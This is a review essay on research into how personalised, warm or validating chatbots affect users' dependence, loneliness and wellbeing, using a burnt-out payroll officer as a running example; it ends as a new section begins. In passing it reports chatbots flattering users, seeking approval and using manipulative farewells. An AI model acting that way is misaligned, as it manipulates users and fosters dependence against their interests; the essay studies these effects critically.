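A chatbot that remembers the payroll officer's last ten bad evenings might seem to know her, and this could speed up the loop. *Personalisation* means giving a chatbot information about the user, from a survey or past conversations, so it can tailor its replies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested its effects on 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

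All participants first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and recent life events. The survey-based chatbot received a summary of these answers, while the memory-based chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations. A control group used a chatbot with neither.

Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate and became more willing to take its advice. The increases were small (d between 0.08 and 0.19 per session). By the end, people also found it more acceptable to seek care or friendship from a chatbot. Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness. It also made no difference in a test of over-reliance, which counted how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted.

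Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes seen in all groups to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeated use from the effects of thinking about one's relationships for five days or getting used to the study.

After the first session, both personalised groups were unexpectedly less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's suggestions (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for survey). The survey group then partly caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. This cannot explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, and that the wording of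 these instructions may have caused the difference.

The memory-based version may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster than in the control group's, although they did not report sharing more. If this holds up, users are poor judges of how much they have told a chatbot.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert, even after adjustment for how comfortable they had been beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. The survey group was significantly more comfortable asking experts than the control group was (d = 0.29). The difference for asking friends was similar in size but not quite significant.

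They suggest that people are less likely to treat a chatbot as a substitute for a friend when it works from a questionnaire, because it seems more like a machine than one that recalls yesterday's conversation. If so, the memory group should have become more reluctant to ask people than the control group, whose chatbot recalled nothing, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot without any memory. Together, these results suggest that the payroll officer could grow attached to a chatbot that doesn't retain their earlier conversations.

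### Wanting it more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a quality they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things and expresses interest in the user. This differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot can be warm and still disagree, or flatter the user in a formal tone.

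The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to create five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional and personal topics or government policy. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the chatbot and their own reactions on scales from 0 to 100.

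In the first session, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Yet users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points averaged over the month, and this gap widened from week to week. At the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and a person who wants something more while liking it less may be becoming dependent on it.

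Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version and was lower with the warmest one, which some people may have found off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less relationship-seeking than the version with the strongest effect.

As a behavioural test, the study let participants choose at the end to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. Warm versions as a whole did not produce more goodbyes than cold ones, so politeness and a month of contact may explain much of this.

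Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of them, wanting had risen and liking had fallen, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They express the effect of warmth as a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected if exposed − share affected if not)

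The number was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. It was 11, a difference of about 9 points, for people who both used a warm version and talked about emotional matters.

The study sorted every participant into one of four profiles by the direction of change, regardless of how serious the change was, so the 23% figure is not a rate of addiction. Someone who became slightly sadder at the end of conversations and slightly less amused by them could count as showing signs of dependency. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Comparing the warm and cold chatbots is more informative, because users of both were about to lose access.

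In this trial, warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, there was no measurable difference in emotional or social health between people who used warm versions and those who used cold ones. People who talked about their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

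The trial by Kirk and colleagues also conflicts with Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment on one link. Ibrahim's participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but in Kirk's trial, feeling connected and understood declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Kirk's British participants used an older and weaker model, talked to it more often and had less choice of topic, any of which could have made the conversations stale. In both trials, people's interest in returning grew or held up, so the payroll officer might keep going back even after the conversations have become less comforting.

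### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known result of an earlier trial, often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, did not come from random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

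These assignments had tiny effects. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The estimated effect on loneliness was 0.04 or less on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Personal conversation may therefore not cause dependence, though Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance compared with policy debates.

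Even the results for voice do not purely reflect random assignment, because the analysis compared people who had used ChatGPT for equally long. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use does harm, the analysis leaves out the harm that the engaging voice causes by keeping people talking.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier after four weeks, saw less of other people and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so chatting may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted more. Losing a job or a partner during the month could also have increased both loneliness and chatting. Fang and colleagues controlled for loneliness at the start, which accounts for long-standing loneliness but not for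 events during the study.

Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season or the holidays. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, reports that 2,539 people joined and only 981 finished. If people who disliked the conversations or felt worse after them were more likely to leave, the results are too favourable.

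The companion paper also analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, using automated classifiers to detect signs of emotional use such as seeking support or expressing affection. The analysis concentrated on voice conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, the majority almost never showed most of these signs. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use mostly stayed level or declined over time, but grew in a small group.

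An average over all users would hardly reflect what happens to this group. A trial with 981 ordinary participants, most of whom used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes, would contain few people like them. Phang and colleagues also knew too little about the heavy users' lives to tell whether the chatbot or something else had increased their emotional use.

Longer surveys show a little better whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. On a single question about emotional isolation,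 greater use did predict more loneliness. The evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness therefore depends on the measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom were surveyed again about a year later. Those who used the platform most intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later and to disclose more. At the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

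This fits the end of the loop, but the measures of later chatbot use, time with others and later wellbeing all come from the same survey. Someone who became unhappy might have withdrawn from friends first and turned to Character.AI afterwards. The association by this route was also small, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of heavier use. About a quarter of the participants (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI altogether, so many people evidently can leave.

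Loss of human contact is the least supported step in the loop. It appears in Zhang and colleagues' survey of companion users, but the three-week experiment found no change in time spent with others. The loss might take longer than three weeks or occur only in heavy users of companion apps. Alternatively, people who already see less of others may be more likely to keep using such apps.

### Reliance that helps

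Whether reliance does harm depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. If the payroll officer relies on one every evening to prepare what she will say to her manager, it is helping her towards a conversation with a person. If she would otherwise lie awake with nobody to call, it may not be replacing any human contact. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, work by De Freitas shows that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

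In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) treat reliance as a problem only when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or takes away someone's autonomy. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours associated with overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in 10.5% (12 conversations).

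Some of the behaviours on their list, such as sharing private details or treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, are hard to tell from ordinary confiding. The count of harm is also uncertain because it includes negative emotions that may have little to do with the chatbot. One woman became distressed when a character suggested therapy, because she could not afford it. The same character had encouraged her to seek support from people. Another of the 12 users credited her companion with keeping her alive, and also felt guilty about not making enough time for it. Classifying users only as "dependent" or "not dependent" would leave out most of this detail.

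### What dependence scales measure

Questionnaires on problematic use can count helpful reliance as dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after they had taken part in an experiment on emotional uses of AI. Scores for problematic use averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had turned to AI for company or escape a year earlier tended to score higher, as did those with other strong motives for using it. What people used AI for explained this link between motives and scores better than how often they used it, and emotional purposes mattered most.

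Part of that result may come from measuring the same thing twice. The questions about emotional purposes covered using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and the scale for problematic use covers turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who uses a chatbot this way and feels better for it will score higher on both.

The researchers also left out two of the original scale's questions because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. The omitted questions were whether people became anxious or irritable when they could not use the chatbot, and whether they had tried to cut down and failed. These come closest to what dependence usually means. Without them, a person can score higher because she is absorbed in her conversations, even if she could easily stop.

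In the original experiment, some participants were assigned to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. A year later, they did not differ detectably from the others in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. This is mildly reassuring about short periods of use, but the groups had only 69 and 45 members by then, and the people who had dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition.

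In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Such critics, as Suh and colleagues summarise them, argue that intensive use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to the rest of someone's life. Shen (2026), who studied users' own accounts of chatbot addiction, agrees that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but also worries about real problems going undiagnosed.

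Forming a habit is weak evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

Scales can also miss dependence, because they rely on people noticing it. Someone who has stopped making decisions without a chatbot may see this as good support and report no difficulty. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of users whom Liu and colleagues had earlier identified as "satisfied dependents". These users were less lonely than others but scored higher for problematic use. Their scores alone cannot show whether the chatbot was helping with their loneliness or keeping them from other company.

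Asking what happens when the chatbot is unavailable would help distinguish harmless reliance from dependence. The payroll officer's nightly conversations would look harmless if she called her friend instead during a week-long outage. If she couldn't decide whether to go to work without asking the chatbot, they would look like dependence, even if she had never spent more than ten minutes a day on them.

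## What AI advice and validation do to wellbeing

A nightly conversation with a chatbot could still be worthwhile if it left the payroll officer calmer and better able to cope. Psychologists studied sympathetic listeners long before chatbots existed, and found that comfort usually feels good to people in distress but does not always help them recover.

### Feeling understood

Psychotherapists use validation deliberately. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes its role in dialectical behaviour therapy, a leading treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. The therapy balances validation with work on changing behaviour. In theory, people calm down when told that their reaction makes sense, and can then learn to manage their feelings. A therapist can validate a client's reaction without approving of what the client plans to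 do next.

The experiments that Kuo and colleagues review give stronger evidence that dismissing people's feelings does harm than that validating them does good. In one, people interviewed about their back pain became less frustrated after validating replies and more frustrated after invalidating ones. In another, students' heart rates during a stressful maths task fell with validating feedback and rose with invalidating feedback. But a third study added a neutral reply and found no significant difference between neutral and validating replies, while invalidating replies raised heart rates. Part of the comfort people get from a chatbot may also come from not being criticised.

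The effect of validation may also depend on the emotion. Kuo and colleagues played 126 students recorded stories of rejection, such as a disastrous job interview, and then told them that either 90% or only 10% of other people had reported the same strongest emotion. Among students told that most others felt the same, those who generally struggled to control their emotions gained more positive feeling than others when they felt shame or sadness, but less when they felt fear. The researchers had expected validation to make anger worse, which would matter to someone furious with her manager. But only eight students in that part of the experiment reported anger or disgust as their strongest emotion, too few for a useful test.

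### Relief without recovery

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) tested the common belief that talking about a bad experience helps people get over it. In each of 89 pairs of friends or relatives, one person watched an upsetting film and then talked about it with the other, who had instructions on how to respond. Some listeners were warm and understanding, while others stayed neutral. Some of each kind also suggested a more positive way of looking at the film. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again.

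People with warm listeners reported feeling closer to them, less lonely and better overall. However, the film lost some of its emotional impact only for people whose listener had suggested a new perspective. Nils and Rimé argue that an emotion keeps coming back as long as the person interprets the event in the same way. Comfort does not change the interpretation, so they expect the relief to fade within hours and the person to want to talk again. This could be why the payroll officer reopens the chatbot every evening. She feels better each time, but she still believes her manager does not care.

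In an earlier experiment that Nils and Rimé describe, some people discussed an upsetting film with a supportive listener and others with one who questioned their perspective. Only the second group recovered better than people who had not talked. But distressed people mostly want comfort and rarely ask for this kind of help. The more intense their experience, the more their listeners comfort them and the less they discuss what happened.

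People can also misjudge what has helped them. Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, asked 115 people, mostly students, to write for 15 minutes about a stressful event from their own lives. Participants then received a comforting reply, a reply that treated the event as something to learn from, or no reply. The researchers expected comfort to work best for people who had written about their deepest emotions. These people liked the comforting reply, but only the reply about learning from the event reduced their distress more than no reply did.

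That reply hardly challenged anyone. It included the sentence "I admire the way you dealt with this situation", and everyone in the group got the same text whatever they had written, so the praise was unearned. These experiments suggest that distressed people benefit from a new way of seeing their situation, which someone can offer kindly and without contradicting them. A chatbot could tell the payroll officer that anyone would be worn out, then ask whether her manager might have requested replacements and been refused.

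### Reassurance and shared rumination

Reassurance can help keep a problem going if someone needs it again and again. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or severe health anxiety repeatedly ask others to confirm that nothing is wrong. According to the theory in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, this works much like repeatedly checking a lock. Asking makes the threat feel smaller and shifts some of the responsibility to the other person. But the one asking never finds out that they could have coped with the doubt, so they soon ask again.

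The psychologist James Coyne proposed in the 1970s that depressed people's requests for reassurance can drive others away, which makes the depression worse. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) combined 38 studies of 6,973 people and found a correlation of 0.32 between excessive reassurance-seeking and depression. In 16 studies, the correlation with rejection by others was 0.14. Excessive reassurance-seeking therefore shares about 10% of its variation with depression and 2% with rejection (the squares of the correlations). The studies measured reassurance-seeking and depression at the same time, so the correlation may arise mainly because depression leads people to seek reassurance.

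A chatbot never loses patience, which spares the user a rejection but also removes a limit on repeating the same conversation. An irritated friend might tell the payroll officer that they have had this conversation five times and that she should talk to her manager.

Co-rumination is when two people go over the same problems excessively. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults and found a correlation of only 0.128, which means co-rumination accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depressive symptoms. The kind of talk may matter more than the amount. *Co-brooding and Co-reflection as Differential Predictors* cites evidence that depressive symptoms increase when friends brood on their problems together and decrease when they reflect on them together. Co-rumination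 also tends to accompany closer friendships, and *More benefits than costs*, which examined changes within the same people, concludes that its benefits outweigh its costs.

Chatbots can make distress worse in a similar way. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes made conversations about relationships more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main study.

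### A UK trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether advice from an ordinary chatbot improves people's wellbeing. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their subject and answered questions about their situation. They then talked for 20 minutes to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

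In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, each with a different combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific, practical advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth, a control group of about 250 people, talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of all participants returned two to three weeks later.

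By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group's rate makes the 75.6% less striking. Most people will act on a suggestion they can easily try, and even the hobby chatbot made about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. The other chatbots made more, which gave people more chances to follow at least one.

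Participants followed advice on health in 73.0% of cases, on relationships in 70.5% and on careers in 64.8%. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers must have calculated them differently, and the gaps between them are more informative than the rates themselves. Only the gap between health and careers was statistically significant. Career advice often takes more than three weeks to carry out, which may explain why people followed it less.

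People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main advice in each conversation was. Even when the stakes were high or very high, people followed the advice in more than 60% of cases. Among people who considered their problem very severe, 62% followed it. The researchers see this as a sign that users do not adjust how much they rely on a chatbot according to what could go wrong.

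That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Most participants brought relatively low-stakes problems. The model also rated only the most prominent advice in each conversation, while participants reported whether they had followed the advice in general. If a chatbot suggested changing careers and updating a CV, someone who had only updated the CV could truthfully report having followed the advice.

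Among people whose chatbot had their personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were at first less willing to act on suggestions from a personalised chatbot. The two findings may still be compatible, because they asked about willingness straight after a conversation, and people may be wary of a suggestion at first but act on it later if it suits their circumstances.

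A language model also rated the overall sycophancy of each conversation, which had no clear link with whether people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues then looked at five kinds of sycophancy separately and found that people were more likely to follow advice from chatbots that flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not varied the amount of flattery, so people already keen to make a change may have attracted more praise and been more likely to act. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so they were not simply using the chatbot to approve plans they had already made.

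### A boost and a fall in wellbeing

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, about subjects such as mood, sleep, depression and work, into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, which is probably a little under a tenth of the usual spread between people. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, small enough to be due to chance.

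The paper describes these results in two ways that seem to contradict each other. Its summary states that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", while the discussion states that conversations "temporarily boosted well-being". The first refers to a difference from the control group and the second to a change from people's own starting point:

difference from control = (after − before, advice group) − (after − before, hobby group)

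The difference between the advice and hobby groups cannot by itself show whether talking about a problem left people feeling worse than when they started. If the hobby group's score rose by 0.12 and the advice group's by 0.03, both groups would feel better than before, but the effect of advice relative to hobbies would be 0.03 − 0.12 = −0.09. The effect would also be −0.09 if the hobby group's score rose by 0.05 and the advice group's fell by 0.04.

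A conversation about hobbies is also a demanding comparison, because talking about a difficult job for 20 minutes might lower anyone's mood, whether the listener is a chatbot or a person. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot and none that talked to a friend, so it mainly compares two topics of conversation. Wellbeing in both groups was roughly back to its starting level at the follow-up, so neither conversation is likely to have had much lasting benefit. Small immediate changes would have been hard to detect, because several of the questionnaires normally ask how people have felt over the past two weeks.

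At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, but this gap was larger, at 0.17, among people who had talked about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is about. Chatbots with personal details in their instructions raised later wellbeing by 0.05 more than chatbots without them, but not above the level of the hobby group.

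An average could hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many moved into the clinical range on short tests for depression and anxiety, or became clearly worse on them. Between 6% and 8% of each group met one of these criteria, with no sign of a difference between groups. Some people who get worse after using a chatbot would therefore have got worse anyway. But 6% to 8% of the hobby group was only 15 to 20 people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase caused by personal advice.

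These results are hard to apply to the payroll officer. She comes back every night, but the trial covered only one conversation. The researchers did not recruit people with a clinical condition, and they told participants to treat the advice with caution. They also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, which may be too generous. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. Even this low figure depends on the judgment of experts who agreed only slightly to fairly well when rating examples to train the filter (0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

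### Mood after a conversation

Studies that measure mood immediately after a chat are more favourable. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same subjects. Everyone then rated their current happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot users were happier after nine of the twelve subjects, and their advantage was about 7 points larger for negative subjects, such as guilt or depression, than for positive ones.

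The chatbot partly matched people's tone but was more positive than they were in 90% of cases, and on negative subjects their own messages gradually became more cheerful. People were happier afterwards if their messages had become more positive than their first one. This pattern is closer to the new perspective in Nils and Rimé's experiment than to simple validation.

Time may explain part of the chatbot's advantage. People who wrote about hurt feelings did so for one minute before rating their happiness, while those who talked to the chatbot had about five minutes for the feelings to fade. On positive subjects, the chatbot users' messages became slightly less cheerful as the conversation went on. Some of the improvement on negative subjects may therefore be an ordinary return to a neutral mood.

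Feeling heard is different from feeling happier. Heffner and colleagues mention earlier studies suggesting that chatbots can make people feel heard, but note that most of these studies asked participants to rate replies in isolation. Ibrahim and colleagues used real conversations in their experiments and found that an affirming chatbot made people feel more understood and improved their mood.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of the warm chatbots felt more understood and connected than users of the cold ones, by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but didn't find the warm chatbots more helpful. Warmth also made no difference to emotional health, so a chatbot can evidently make people feel understood for a month without improving their general wellbeing.

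### Chatbots designed as therapy

Some chatbots are built to treat distress, often with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials that compared these chatbots with control groups. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by a Cohen's d of 0.40. This means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 61% of the time. The effect varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so its size probably depended on the chatbot or the control group.

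The same review found practically no effect on anxiety in eight studies with 1,161 participants (d = 0.03). *The Digital Mirror*, a broader review, concludes that such systems appear to reduce both anxiety and depression in the short term. One of its main examples is a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, which tested a month of treatment with a generative chatbot and included 210 patients. A single trial can have a good result even if the average effect is near zero, and the combined studies are a better guide to how a typical CBT chatbot affects anxiety.

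Trials need a control group because distressed people often improve on their own. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, a 2026 trial, tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a questionnaire a month later, distress had fallen in both groups, by an average of 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group.

 

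About three-quarters of the chatbot users' improvement would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot. The remaining difference was small (d = 0.26), but it was still present a month after a single session.

In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, users described a chatbot as emotionally validating, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the chatbot caused. People with the worst symptoms seemed to improve most, which could mean that the chatbot helped them most. The same pattern would also appear if people joined the study during an unusually bad week and then returned to normal.

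Chatbots can also help people who are not ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, the wellbeing app that never used manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' test. Participants given the app used it about three and a half days a week, more than the two days the study required. Their sense of belonging and closeness to their university improved, while the control group's stayed about the same. The benefits did not differ detectably between people who began with better mental health and those who began with worse.

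### Why the results differ

The results depend on when researchers measured wellbeing, whom they studied and what they compared the chatbot with.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Time of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | 527 people | Writing a journal | Straight after | Happier, especially after negative subjects |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | Chat about hobbies | Straight after | Wellbeing 0.09 lower |
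| Luettgau and colleagues | The same adults | Chat about hobbies | Two to three weeks | No difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Colder chatbots | Four weeks | No difference in emotional health |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | People distressed by a breakup | Control group | One month | Slightly less distress (d = 0.26) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 1,301 people in ten trials | Control groups | End of treatment | Less depression (d = 0.40) |

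Heffner's and Luettgau's immediate results are compatible because a chatbot's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. It looks best against an activity that does little for mood, such as a minute of writing about guilt, and worst against a pleasant conversation with another chatbot. Talking to a chatbot about a problem may be better than writing about it alone but less enjoyable than talking to one about gardening.

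Lasting benefits appeared mainly in trials of chatbots designed for a particular purpose. Some of these trials also recruited people with a problem to treat, who had more room to improve than a cross-section of British adults. Few trials give the same people an ordinary chatbot, so it is hard to separate the effect of the design from the effect of who took part.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a design that could separate the two. It randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.5 or more. That is larger than the average effect of CBT chatbots on depression compared with control groups, and the difference between two chatbots is likely to be even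 smaller than that average.

### Separating validation from the rest

None of these trials isolates the effect of validation on lasting wellbeing. Therapy chatbots combine validation with exercises, advice and regular attention. Luettgau and colleagues varied three features of their chatbots, but not validation.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing validation on its own, since their chatbots differed in warmth while people talked for the same length of time about the same range of subjects. But the warm chatbots also joked and claimed to have had experiences of their own, which a chatbot can do without telling users that their feelings make sense. The subject of conversation affected emotional health more than warmth did. People who discussed politics for a month ended it in better emotional health than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, but people who discussed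 their feelings did not. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial. They suggest that emotional conversations may do no direct harm but take up time that people could use for something more useful.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested empathy more directly, using three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Participants tried different versions in turn and, on average, were slightly more inclined to follow the one without empathy. Over time, their inclination rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale for the empathetic version and fell by 0.25 points for the one without empathy, but the margins of error were about as large as these changes. The study measured exercise and motivation, so it cannot show whether empathy made anyone feel better.

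Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment that varied how affirming a chatbot was. The affirming chatbot supported both people's feelings and their plans, so the experiment cannot show which kind of support improved their mood.

A better trial would vary validation of feelings and endorsement of plans separately, much as Nils and Rimé varied warmth and reframing. The chatbot would tell only some people in the payroll officer's position that their exhaustion makes sense. Within each group, it would endorse some people's plan to resign and ask the others about savings and sick leave. All the conversations would be equally long, and a further group would use no chatbot. Several months later, the researchers would ask everyone how they were and whether they still had a job.

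## Why burnout and career change may increase exposure

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome caused by long-lasting stress at work that has not been managed successfully. Its three parts are exhaustion, growing distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of doing the job less well. The organisation classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a disease, and uses the term only for work. After four months of covering two vacant posts, the payroll officer seems to have at least the first two parts.

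A career transition is a period when someone's working life changes, for example because they change occupation, lose a job, return from parental leave or retire. Many people ask for advice at such times, and careers are the second most common topic when people ask Claude for personal guidance.

People who are burnt out or changing careers may be more likely to accept a chatbot's bad advice, or may lose more by following it. This is an inference, because the trials by Luettgau, Ibrahim and Kirk and their colleagues recruited broad samples of adults rather than people in these situations. Sharma and colleagues did find more potential for harm in conversations with more vulnerable users, but their measure of vulnerability was not specific to work. The argument therefore has to combine psychological research on burnout with research on how chatbots affect people in general, and some of its steps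 are much better supported than others.

### Attention, memory and planning

The best-supported reason burnout may increase exposure is its link with poorer thinking. *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin, Domellöf and colleagues, 2022) combined 17 studies that compared 730 patients with 649 healthy people. The patients did worse on cognitive tests, including tests of memory. According to *Burnout and Cognitive Performance*, the main problems concern memory, attention and executive functions, which are the skills people use to direct their thoughts and behaviour towards a goal, such as planning and holding back an impulse. Someone deciding whether to resign needs all of these to remember her notice period, compare several options and avoid resigning on impulse.

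The payroll officer, however, is still working and is not a patient. *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* calls this stage non-clinical burnout, and its symptoms are relatively mild. Results from people ill enough for a diagnosis may therefore exaggerate her difficulties. The evidence on job performance is more reassuring. *The link between burnout and job performance*, which combined 45 studies, found a correlation of −0.17 between exhaustion and performance, so the two share only about 3% of their variation. Exhausted people seem to do their jobs almost as well as others, although familiar work may demand less planning than an unfamiliar decision.

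How foggy people feel is a poor guide to how well they can think. *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* reports that earlier studies found weak or no associations between patients' complaints about their thinking and their scores on cognitive tests. Perfectionism or low self-esteem could make ordinary lapses seem worse than they are. A burnt-out person may therefore leave a decision to a chatbot because she believes she can't judge an argument, even though she can.

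Cognitive difficulties may also be a cause of burnout as well as an effect. *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* describes a vicious circle in which people who find it hard to focus, decide and manage their time are more prone to burnout, which then weakens these skills further.

All these studies tested thinking, not the use of AI advice. A direct test would give people with and without burnout the same flawed advice from a chatbot and count how many in each group noticed the flaw.

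### Relief and cynicism

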